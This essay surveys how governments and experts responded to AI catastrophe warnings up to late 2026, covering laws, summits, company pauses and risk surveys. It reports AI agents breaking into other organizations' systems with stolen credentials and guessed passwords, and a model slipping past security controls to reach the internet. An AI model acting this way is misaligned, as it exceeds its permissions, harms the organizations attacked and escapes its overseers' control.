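In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate and to meet again. Britain also turned a £100 million taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The institute needs companies' consent because no British law requires developers to hand over their models or lets the institute stop a release. In 2024 ministers promised a law on the most powerful models, then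 repeatedly postponed it.

Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry, to make companies report their plans and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No known model was that large at the time. The dangers Biden listed included a model that escapes human control by deceiving people, but companies only had to report and could keep training. Officials might well start with reporting rules because they believed in the danger but had no workable way to reduce it, or because they were skeptical and wanted better evidence, so the order doesn't show which view they held.

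At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is the strongest promise in the record, but each company sets its own level and no government can enforce the promise.

#### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have gone much further. Under the bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Hinton and Bengio supported it, and Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September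 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a panel of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which legislators defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns. SB 53 leaves out the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its liability for disasters. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according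 to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that by September 2026 California had also enacted rules for independent auditors of AI products, with OpenAI's support. The states have therefore moved partway back toward the bill Newsom vetoed.

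#### Washington's reversal and Europe's delay

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Three weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned them against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, for different reasons. British officials complained that it dealt too little with national security.

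Trump has also tried to stop states from making their own AI laws (McQue 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*), but Congress has not helped him much. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

The EU's delay to its duties on high-risk uses of AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover areas such as hiring, credit and policing, so the delay has almost nothing to do with extinction. But on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society as a whole, and the code of practice that most of the big companies signed lists loss of control among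 those risks. The Commission can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. No other government has comparable powers over catastrophic risk, but the Commission has had them for only four months and nobody yet knows how it will use them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, four AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures by date.

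| Disclosed | Company | What its AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a software flaw that nobody had known about |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Hacked three organizations, as staff found when they reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | Hacked another company during a security test that left it connected to the internet by mistake |
| 18 September | Google | Hacked three companies in May, using passwords that it had guessed or found in a public repository |

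Political scientists would ask whether these were focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and congressional hearings. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at about the same time.

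The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the classic example of a disaster that led to a law. Congress had argued over oil spill legislation for about 14 years when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled some 11 million gallons. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Disasters don't always have this effect. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more work in Congress on reducing future damage than hurricanes did, and he thought this was because an organized community of earthquake scientists and engineers had proposals ready.

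The AI incidents only partly meet Birkland's definition. They were a sign of possible greater harm, and they came close together. But the break-ins had no significant consequences, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, so reporters had nothing like oil-covered seabirds to film. The public also learned of them late. Google admitted that its model had hacked the three companies only after the Wall Street Journal asked, four months after the hacks. AI does have an organized community with proposals ready, which by Birkland's reasoning should make a more harmful incident likely to produce a law.

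The incidents led to some official action. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent a formal inquiry about the attack on Hugging Face by some 700 AI agents. But Congress reacted far more strongly to Coxon's resignation and his September posts than to the attack or OpenAI's July admission. The August recess may explain part of the delay, and the incidents probably made Coxon easier to believe, so the effects of the incidents and the posts are hard to separate.

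### How Washington answered the September warnings

Three days after Coxon resigned, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, already had a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into every AI system so that a person could turn it off. Moran also urged caution and wanted AI "to flourish". Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a bipartisan committee on AI. According to The Korea Daily, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was drafting a law on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

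Republican leaders in the House showed no urgency. With four working days left before a six-week recess and the election, Speaker Mike Johnson used some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers. The House probably could not have done much in four days, but Johnson gave no sign of planning anything broader afterward.

Some of the doubters were Democrats. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because its members could study the subject for everyone else. The skepticism was reasonable, but the lawmaker was perhaps also leaving the work to others.

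Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more scathing. He described the warnings as a fear of data centers and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets, and said that competition, industry cooperation and open communication with government could reduce the risks enough. But the Pentagon was fighting a lawsuit from Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk. Michael said his department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. He may have been sincere, but the dispute also gave him reasons to belittle the company's staff.

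Trump, who had said he was not concerned, framed the matter as a race. He told technology executives at an event in September, "We're leading now over China and everyone else."

#### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar presented the most drastic proposal. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also halt work on other advanced systems until the government had written safety rules.

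Among the American proposals, only theirs would do roughly what the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence asked for. It would also be the hardest to carry out. Congress would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court to tell when a company had begun building it, and an American ban would not bind China. The outgoing Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to pass far milder restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

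#### The White House Accord

Six days after Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It fills one page. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't hack into systems unintentionally.
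2. A team inside the company checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The fourth of these is unusual because it makes directors answer for what engineers find. But the government lets the companies choose the auditor and the method. They did not promise to stop training a model that failed the checks, so the accord is weaker in that respect than the commitments 16 companies made in Seoul. Some large firms did not join. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signers left open the possibility that its measures could become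 law.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. That fairly describes what Trump wanted but slightly understates the accord's importance, because companies that accept outside auditors make it easier for a later Congress to require them.

Trump's government also began talking to China about AI. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the most advanced systems, according to Axios. Amodei praised the hotline in his November essay. A hotline helps most after something has gone wrong. But most opponents of a unilateral slowdown say that rivals would overtake, and two governments have to talk before they can agree on a slower pace.

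### Whether Anthropic halted or delayed its training

On 30 November Amodei announced a change at Anthropic, which news outlets described differently. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, wrote that the company was "halting development" of its most advanced models over fears that humans could lose control of them. IBTimes UK reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* that Anthropic would delay training its next one.

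Amodei's own words support the second version. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had "delayed" the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The start moved from November to January, a wait of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Common Dreams had a point about the motive, since alignment is largely about keeping control, but the company had not halted development.

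Anthropic has also held back the general release of new advanced models, a separate step from its delay in training, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This did not stop it from updating the models it already sells. Daily Sabah reports that the company has moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

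OpenAI paused for a different reason. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

Both companies acted before any American law required it, and either can reverse its decision. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents his measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it to help build the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the head of the company winning the race should not set the pace, even if his concern is genuine. Amodei now partly agrees, and wants compulsory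 rules, as in aviation and medicine, because he thinks one company that ignored a voluntary system could endanger everybody.

Investors do not seem to have penalized Anthropic much for slowing down so far. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but that is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

### Prospects in the new Congress

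On 2 December, two days after Amodei's essay, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He pointed to recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and to a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and suggested they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns". The Common Dreams report gives no evidence that AI caused the disruptions. Sanders acknowledged that his critics might be right that AI will develop safely without new laws, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He will reintroduce his bill in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

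Milder ideas have more support. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent testing of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reporting, and a kill switch for certain companies' systems. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow development. Lawmakers have not decided whether to create a new Senate committee or whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, while Trump has opposed state regulation altogether.

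Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable, since "he changes his mind every day". One analyst told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to match their bills to the legislative framework that the White House issued in March. That framework covers children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not catastrophic risk, so a bill that matches it could become law without dealing with the danger that Coxon and Hubinger described.

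Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is more hopeful than she was a year ago because the public has become more engaged and several states have passed laws, though she is also an advocate, since her institute wants compulsory audits. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign costing at least a million dollars for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

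### Why officials prepare too little for disasters in general

Officials also neglect dangers that nobody disputes. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American counties' votes in presidential elections with federal disaster spending in those counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Over the two decades they studied, the government spent an average of roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million a year on preparedness.

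Their finding may not hold for larger sums, because preparedness spending was so small that voters may hardly have noticed it. Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) showed with a mathematical model that even rational voters can discourage prevention when they cannot tell whether the spending was needed or a politician was wasting money.

Applied to AI, the finding predicts that a president would gain more from responding well to an AI disaster than from preventing one. This doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate and no election afterward. But the incentive should still influence officials, who make decisions in ordinary election years, when few voters rank AI highly among their concerns and preventing a disaster wins no votes.

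Pandemics are the closest precedent, because scientists agreed about the danger and knew much of the remedy. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed that the world spend $4.5 billion a year on preparing for pandemics, and put the expected losses from them at more than $60 billion a year. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Weeks later, researchers scored 195 countries on health security, and the average was 40 out of 100.

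In 2019, months before COVID-19 arrived, the US health department ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which an imaginary flu from China killed 586,000 Americans. Participants found that agencies were short of money and confused about who was in charge. By then, Congress had cut the main federal grant for hospital preparedness to roughly half its 2004 level.

Governments can neglect a warning even when it has strong evidence, broad agreement and a known remedy, so their slow response to AI warnings doesn't necessarily mean that officials disbelieve the researchers. But pandemic planning also gives cautious officials a reason to hesitate, because preparations can fail or be aimed at the wrong danger. The United States scored highest of the 195 countries assessed for pandemic preparedness in 2019, then lost more than a million people to COVID-19. Britain's official inquiry concluded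 in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were for influenza.

### Competing explanations for official inaction

*Complacency* is the interpretation closest to normalcy bias, and some evidence suggests that politicians are prone to it. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave similar decision problems to sitting politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and the politicians were more likely to choose whichever option the researchers described as the status quo. Michael's remarks about well-written tweets sound complacent. But within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, Trump's government announced the accord and the channel to China. Those steps required little of the government, so they are only weak evidence against complacency.

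The fear that China would overtake the United States explains more. Officials who have this fear would be expected to refuse to slow down alone, but to accept measures that don't slow development and to welcome an agreement with Beijing. Trump's record in September fits this. Amodei shares the fear. He thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most, so his six-week delay used up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But the outgoing Congress also failed to require audits or incident reports, and competition with China is a poor excuse for that because these measures would hardly slow anyone.

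Lobbying may be part of the explanation. SB 53 dropped most of the provisions that OpenAI, Google and Meta disliked in SB 1047, and in 2026 well-funded political committees supported candidates who favoured faster development. But companies have also begun asking for regulation. "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated", said Representative Greg Landsman, who blamed Speaker Johnson for the lack of it. A company can sincerely want regulation and still fight a particular bill that would cost it money, so public statements are weaker evidence than records of what each company told legislators about each bill. Even the history of SB 1047 does not clearly show the effect of lobbying, because Newsom's academic advisers, who had no products to protect, also preferred transparency.

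Honest disagreement about the risk plainly explains part of how governments have responded. The anonymous Democrat had no obvious reason to flatter the industry, and Moran sponsored a safety bill while arguing for restraint. Skeptical officials would probably fund testing before restricting anything, and Britain has done roughly that since 2023. The Trump administration also kept the American testing institute founded under Biden, though it renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Disagreement alone is a weaker explanation for the administration's decision to revoke the order that made companies report their test results, since those reports were an easy way for officials unsure about the risk to learn more.

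Some officials worry about regulating too early. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that nobody knows enough to control a young technology well, and that by the time they do, it has become hard to change. Newsom made a version of this argument in his veto message. Fixed thresholds do age badly, because the number of computing operations is at best a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Amodei worries instead that governments are acting too late, and wrote earlier in 2026 that their first steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI. He wants an agency such as CAISI to set limits on what models may be able to do without better safeguards, so that Congress would not have to write numbers into law, but he does not suggest any numbers.

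## Expert forecasts and the case for skepticism

Officials and citizens who discounted the extinction warnings had some support from experts, whose estimates of the risk range from about 0.1 percent to 50 percent. Such a wide range is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, since even the most skeptical groups put the risk above zero. Skepticism also explains less of the public's response than one might expect, because many Americans seem to rate the risk higher than AI researchers do.

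### What experts and forecasters estimated

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, publishing the results in July 2023. The tournament brought together 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records of predicting political and economic events. For several months they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, the organizers partly rewarded participants for guessing what the other groups would say. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

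The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and months of argument barely narrowed the difference. Both groups gave far lower estimates than some well-known people who have warned of catastrophe. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* compares their estimates for extinction from all causes, 1 percent for the superforecasters and 6 percent for the experts, with the philosopher Toby Ord's 16 percent, though Ord's figure also includes a permanent collapse of civilization. The blogger had put the risk from AI alone at 33 percent, and asked whether he should lower it.

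The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then tried to find out why people disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, in April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried. Afterward, the skeptics still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, and the worried group at about 20 percent. But when FRI asked about the next thousand years, and about outcomes such as extinction or a steep fall in population, the skeptics' estimate was roughly 30 percent and the worried group's roughly 40 percent. The skeptics mostly doubted that AI would become so dangerous this century.

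AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace runs, has since 2016 surveyed a broader group, researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it asked them for the probability that AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median had doubled.

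The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questioned a new panel in May and June 2026. The panel's forecasts, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
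| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of human power, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of human power, no date | 10% |
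| FRI's expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| FRI's expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

The median's doubling from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024 probably overstates how far opinion moved. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 as soon as slightly more than half choose 10 or above. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance in 2023, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51 percent for three versions of the question combined, and the mean rose only to 18.3 percent.

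Critics have attacked these surveys on several grounds. In the latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed answers from 1,580. It thinks the leading AI companies are underrepresented because their staff now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing and connects it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has made AI extinction one of its main causes. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. In 2023, her team kept hints about the questions out of the invitation so that worried researchers would not be more likely to respond. That helps, but the views of the nine in ten who did not respond remain unknown.

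AI researchers, like voters, tend to put other problems ahead of extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent thought that AI making false information such as deepfakes easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. If people who work on AI can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still put other problems first, ignorance isn't needed to explain why voters do the same.

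The researchers also disagreed on what to do. When asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the two surveys asked different questions.

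### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nearly every group expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2025 FRI checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had put the chance of that by then at 2.3 percent, and the AI experts at 8.6 percent. Both groups had also underestimated how well AI models would do on three standard tests, the superforecasters by more each time.

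AI researchers have also kept revising their forecasts. In 2016 they thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2024 they had moved that date to 2042, which cut the expected wait from 45 years to 18. But when AI Impacts asked the 2024 respondents about every occupation instead of every task, they said 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the gap between the two wordings was even larger in 2023, at more than 69 years. Because a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, readers have good reason to treat the extinction figures with caution as well.

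FRI found no sign that the AI experts, who forecast AI progress more accurately, are also closer to the truth about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, and people with higher estimates of extinction risk were not reliably better or worse forecasters than people with lower ones.

The missed forecasts also matter because the 2026 panel's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is five times as high if progress is rapid. Anyone reassured in 2023 by forecasters who expected slow progress should have become more worried as the progress arrived, even if they changed their mind about nothing else. The superforecasters may have become more worried too. In 2026, FRI asked about the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 70 percent among superforecasters and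 62 percent among experts. Both groups mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which fall far short of extinction.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful case against the numbers in a 2024 article on why such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

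1. **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash because millions of drivers have crashed. No species has been destroyed by its own software, so there is nothing comparable to count.
2. **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and a count of asteroids. Nobody has a theory of that kind for AI.
3. **Judgment.** What remains is a person's own sense of how likely it is, which a percentage makes look more exact than it is.

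A good track record does not make the third kind of forecast reliable. A forecaster who is excellent on elections might overstate the chance of rare disasters a hundredfold, and no one would find out, because the disasters would not happen either way. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, which a stranger's hunch does not provide.

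Some of the people warning about AI partly agree with the skeptics. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the insiders' percentages guesswork. A quarter of the researchers surveyed in 2024 gave 1 percent or less, and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a layperson who would normally defer to a consensus has none to defer to.

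The usual reply is that precaution does not require a precise probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years, that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that this is enough to justify urgent research and precaution. Even the superforecasters' figure supports a version of this argument. A policy that cut the risk of extinction from 0.38 to 0.28 percent would save about 340,000 American lives on average. American regulators value a life saved at around $13 million when they judge safety rules, so the policy would be worth more than $4 trillion before any discount for deaths decades away.

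This calculation depends on the probability of catastrophe and on how much a policy would reduce it, and a skeptic can reject both estimates. If the true risk is one in a million, the expected benefit is close to zero. No one has shown that a given policy would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, or even that it would not raise the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures aimed at a superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be more ordinary. The argument from small probabilities is therefore strong for cheap steps such as testing and incident reports, and much weaker for a permanent ban.

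Low forecasts are also a poor argument against regulation, because some of them assume that governments will regulate. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists presumably expect governments to step in, and some members of FRI's panel did. They doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to force protective rules first.

### AI as a normal technology

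Narayanan and Kapoor also offer their own account of where AI is going. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and their newsletter treat AI as transformative in the way that electricity was. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild them around the new machines. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's effects likewise depend less on what models can do than on how fast organizations put them to use, which remains slow even when everybody can open a chatbot. They think society has time to notice failures and adapt, so governments should make themselves resilient to many kinds of harm instead of preparing for a single runaway machine.

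The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving within a few years, disputes nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can improve, and that people could control a superintelligence without first aligning its aims with theirs. But the two camps also wrote a joint text, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). They agree there that until a strong form of artificial general intelligence appears, AI is a tool that will go on failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029. They disagree mainly about whether that stronger AI is coming soon.

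Other skeptics ask exactly how everyone would die. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that a scientific claim must be one that people can prove or disprove. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, said that making a virus takes exact temperatures, timing and order, and that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too. Coxon has conceded that he finds specific scenarios very difficult to convey, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Nate Soares of MIRI answers that a self-improving AI could work in an automated laboratory. That is possible, but it assumes the capabilities that Xing doubts.

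Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that he worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI. That is a reason to spend more on laboratory safety, but it does not settle how much to spend on AI safety.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens one skeptical argument, that AI systems take dangerous steps nobody asked for only in thought experiments. AI agents took such steps during a test, and the people running it did not notice at first. According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Discounting loss of control was therefore more reasonable in 2024 than in September 2026. The attack does not answer Xing's objection, however, because breaking into a computer tells us little about whether an AI could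 make and spread a disease. Narayanan and Kapoor could also fairly call it the kind of security failure that resilience is meant to handle.

### Whether the warners are selling something

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, told CityNews that the extinction arguments "don't really hold water" and that the leading companies like them because they help with recruitment. Benthall (2026) pointed out in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the September warnings came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

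Big Technology replies that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because hearings and pauses are the last thing a company wants before a share sale. The outcome does not clearly support either argument. Anthropic raised $81 billion two months later, so the warnings did not scare investors off, but the sale may have succeeded in spite of them. Big Technology also notes that individuals can gain from speaking out, through podcasts, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, which does not make them wrong.

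The best evidence against the marketing theory comes from people with no AI products to sell. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. The AI Impacts respondents are even better evidence, because they got no publicity for answering the survey and probably included relatively few company staff. Half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

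Skeptics have a stronger case when they say the public hears from an unusual group. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade admits it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

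Researchers' beliefs also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more doubtful than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more, since they see unreleased systems. They may also have taken the job because they already believed in rapid progress.

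### Earlier alarms about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by the standards of later models, and critics have since cited the episode as proof that AI companies exaggerate. Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped develop the model.

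Other forecasts have also held up poorly. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen with AI within five years, or ten at most, but nothing on that scale had happened by the end of 2024. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

These cases justify some skepticism about the dates that warners give. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, shows this skepticism in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, where he says that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but gives a plausible account of how recklessly the companies think. The cases are weak evidence against the danger itself. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned spam rather than extinction, and it was more early than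 wrong, since people now use AI to produce fake news and impersonate others. Nobody seems to have tested whether the public remembers any of these episodes, and researchers mostly failed to find a cry-wolf effect after hurricanes.

### Whether informed people worry less

If the warnings were weak, people who know a lot about AI should recognize that. In its March 2026 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how much they knew about AI and how concerned they were.

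| Knows about AI | Very concerned | Not concerned at all |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 10% |
| A good amount | 39% | 5% |
| Just some | 35% | 7% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 15% |

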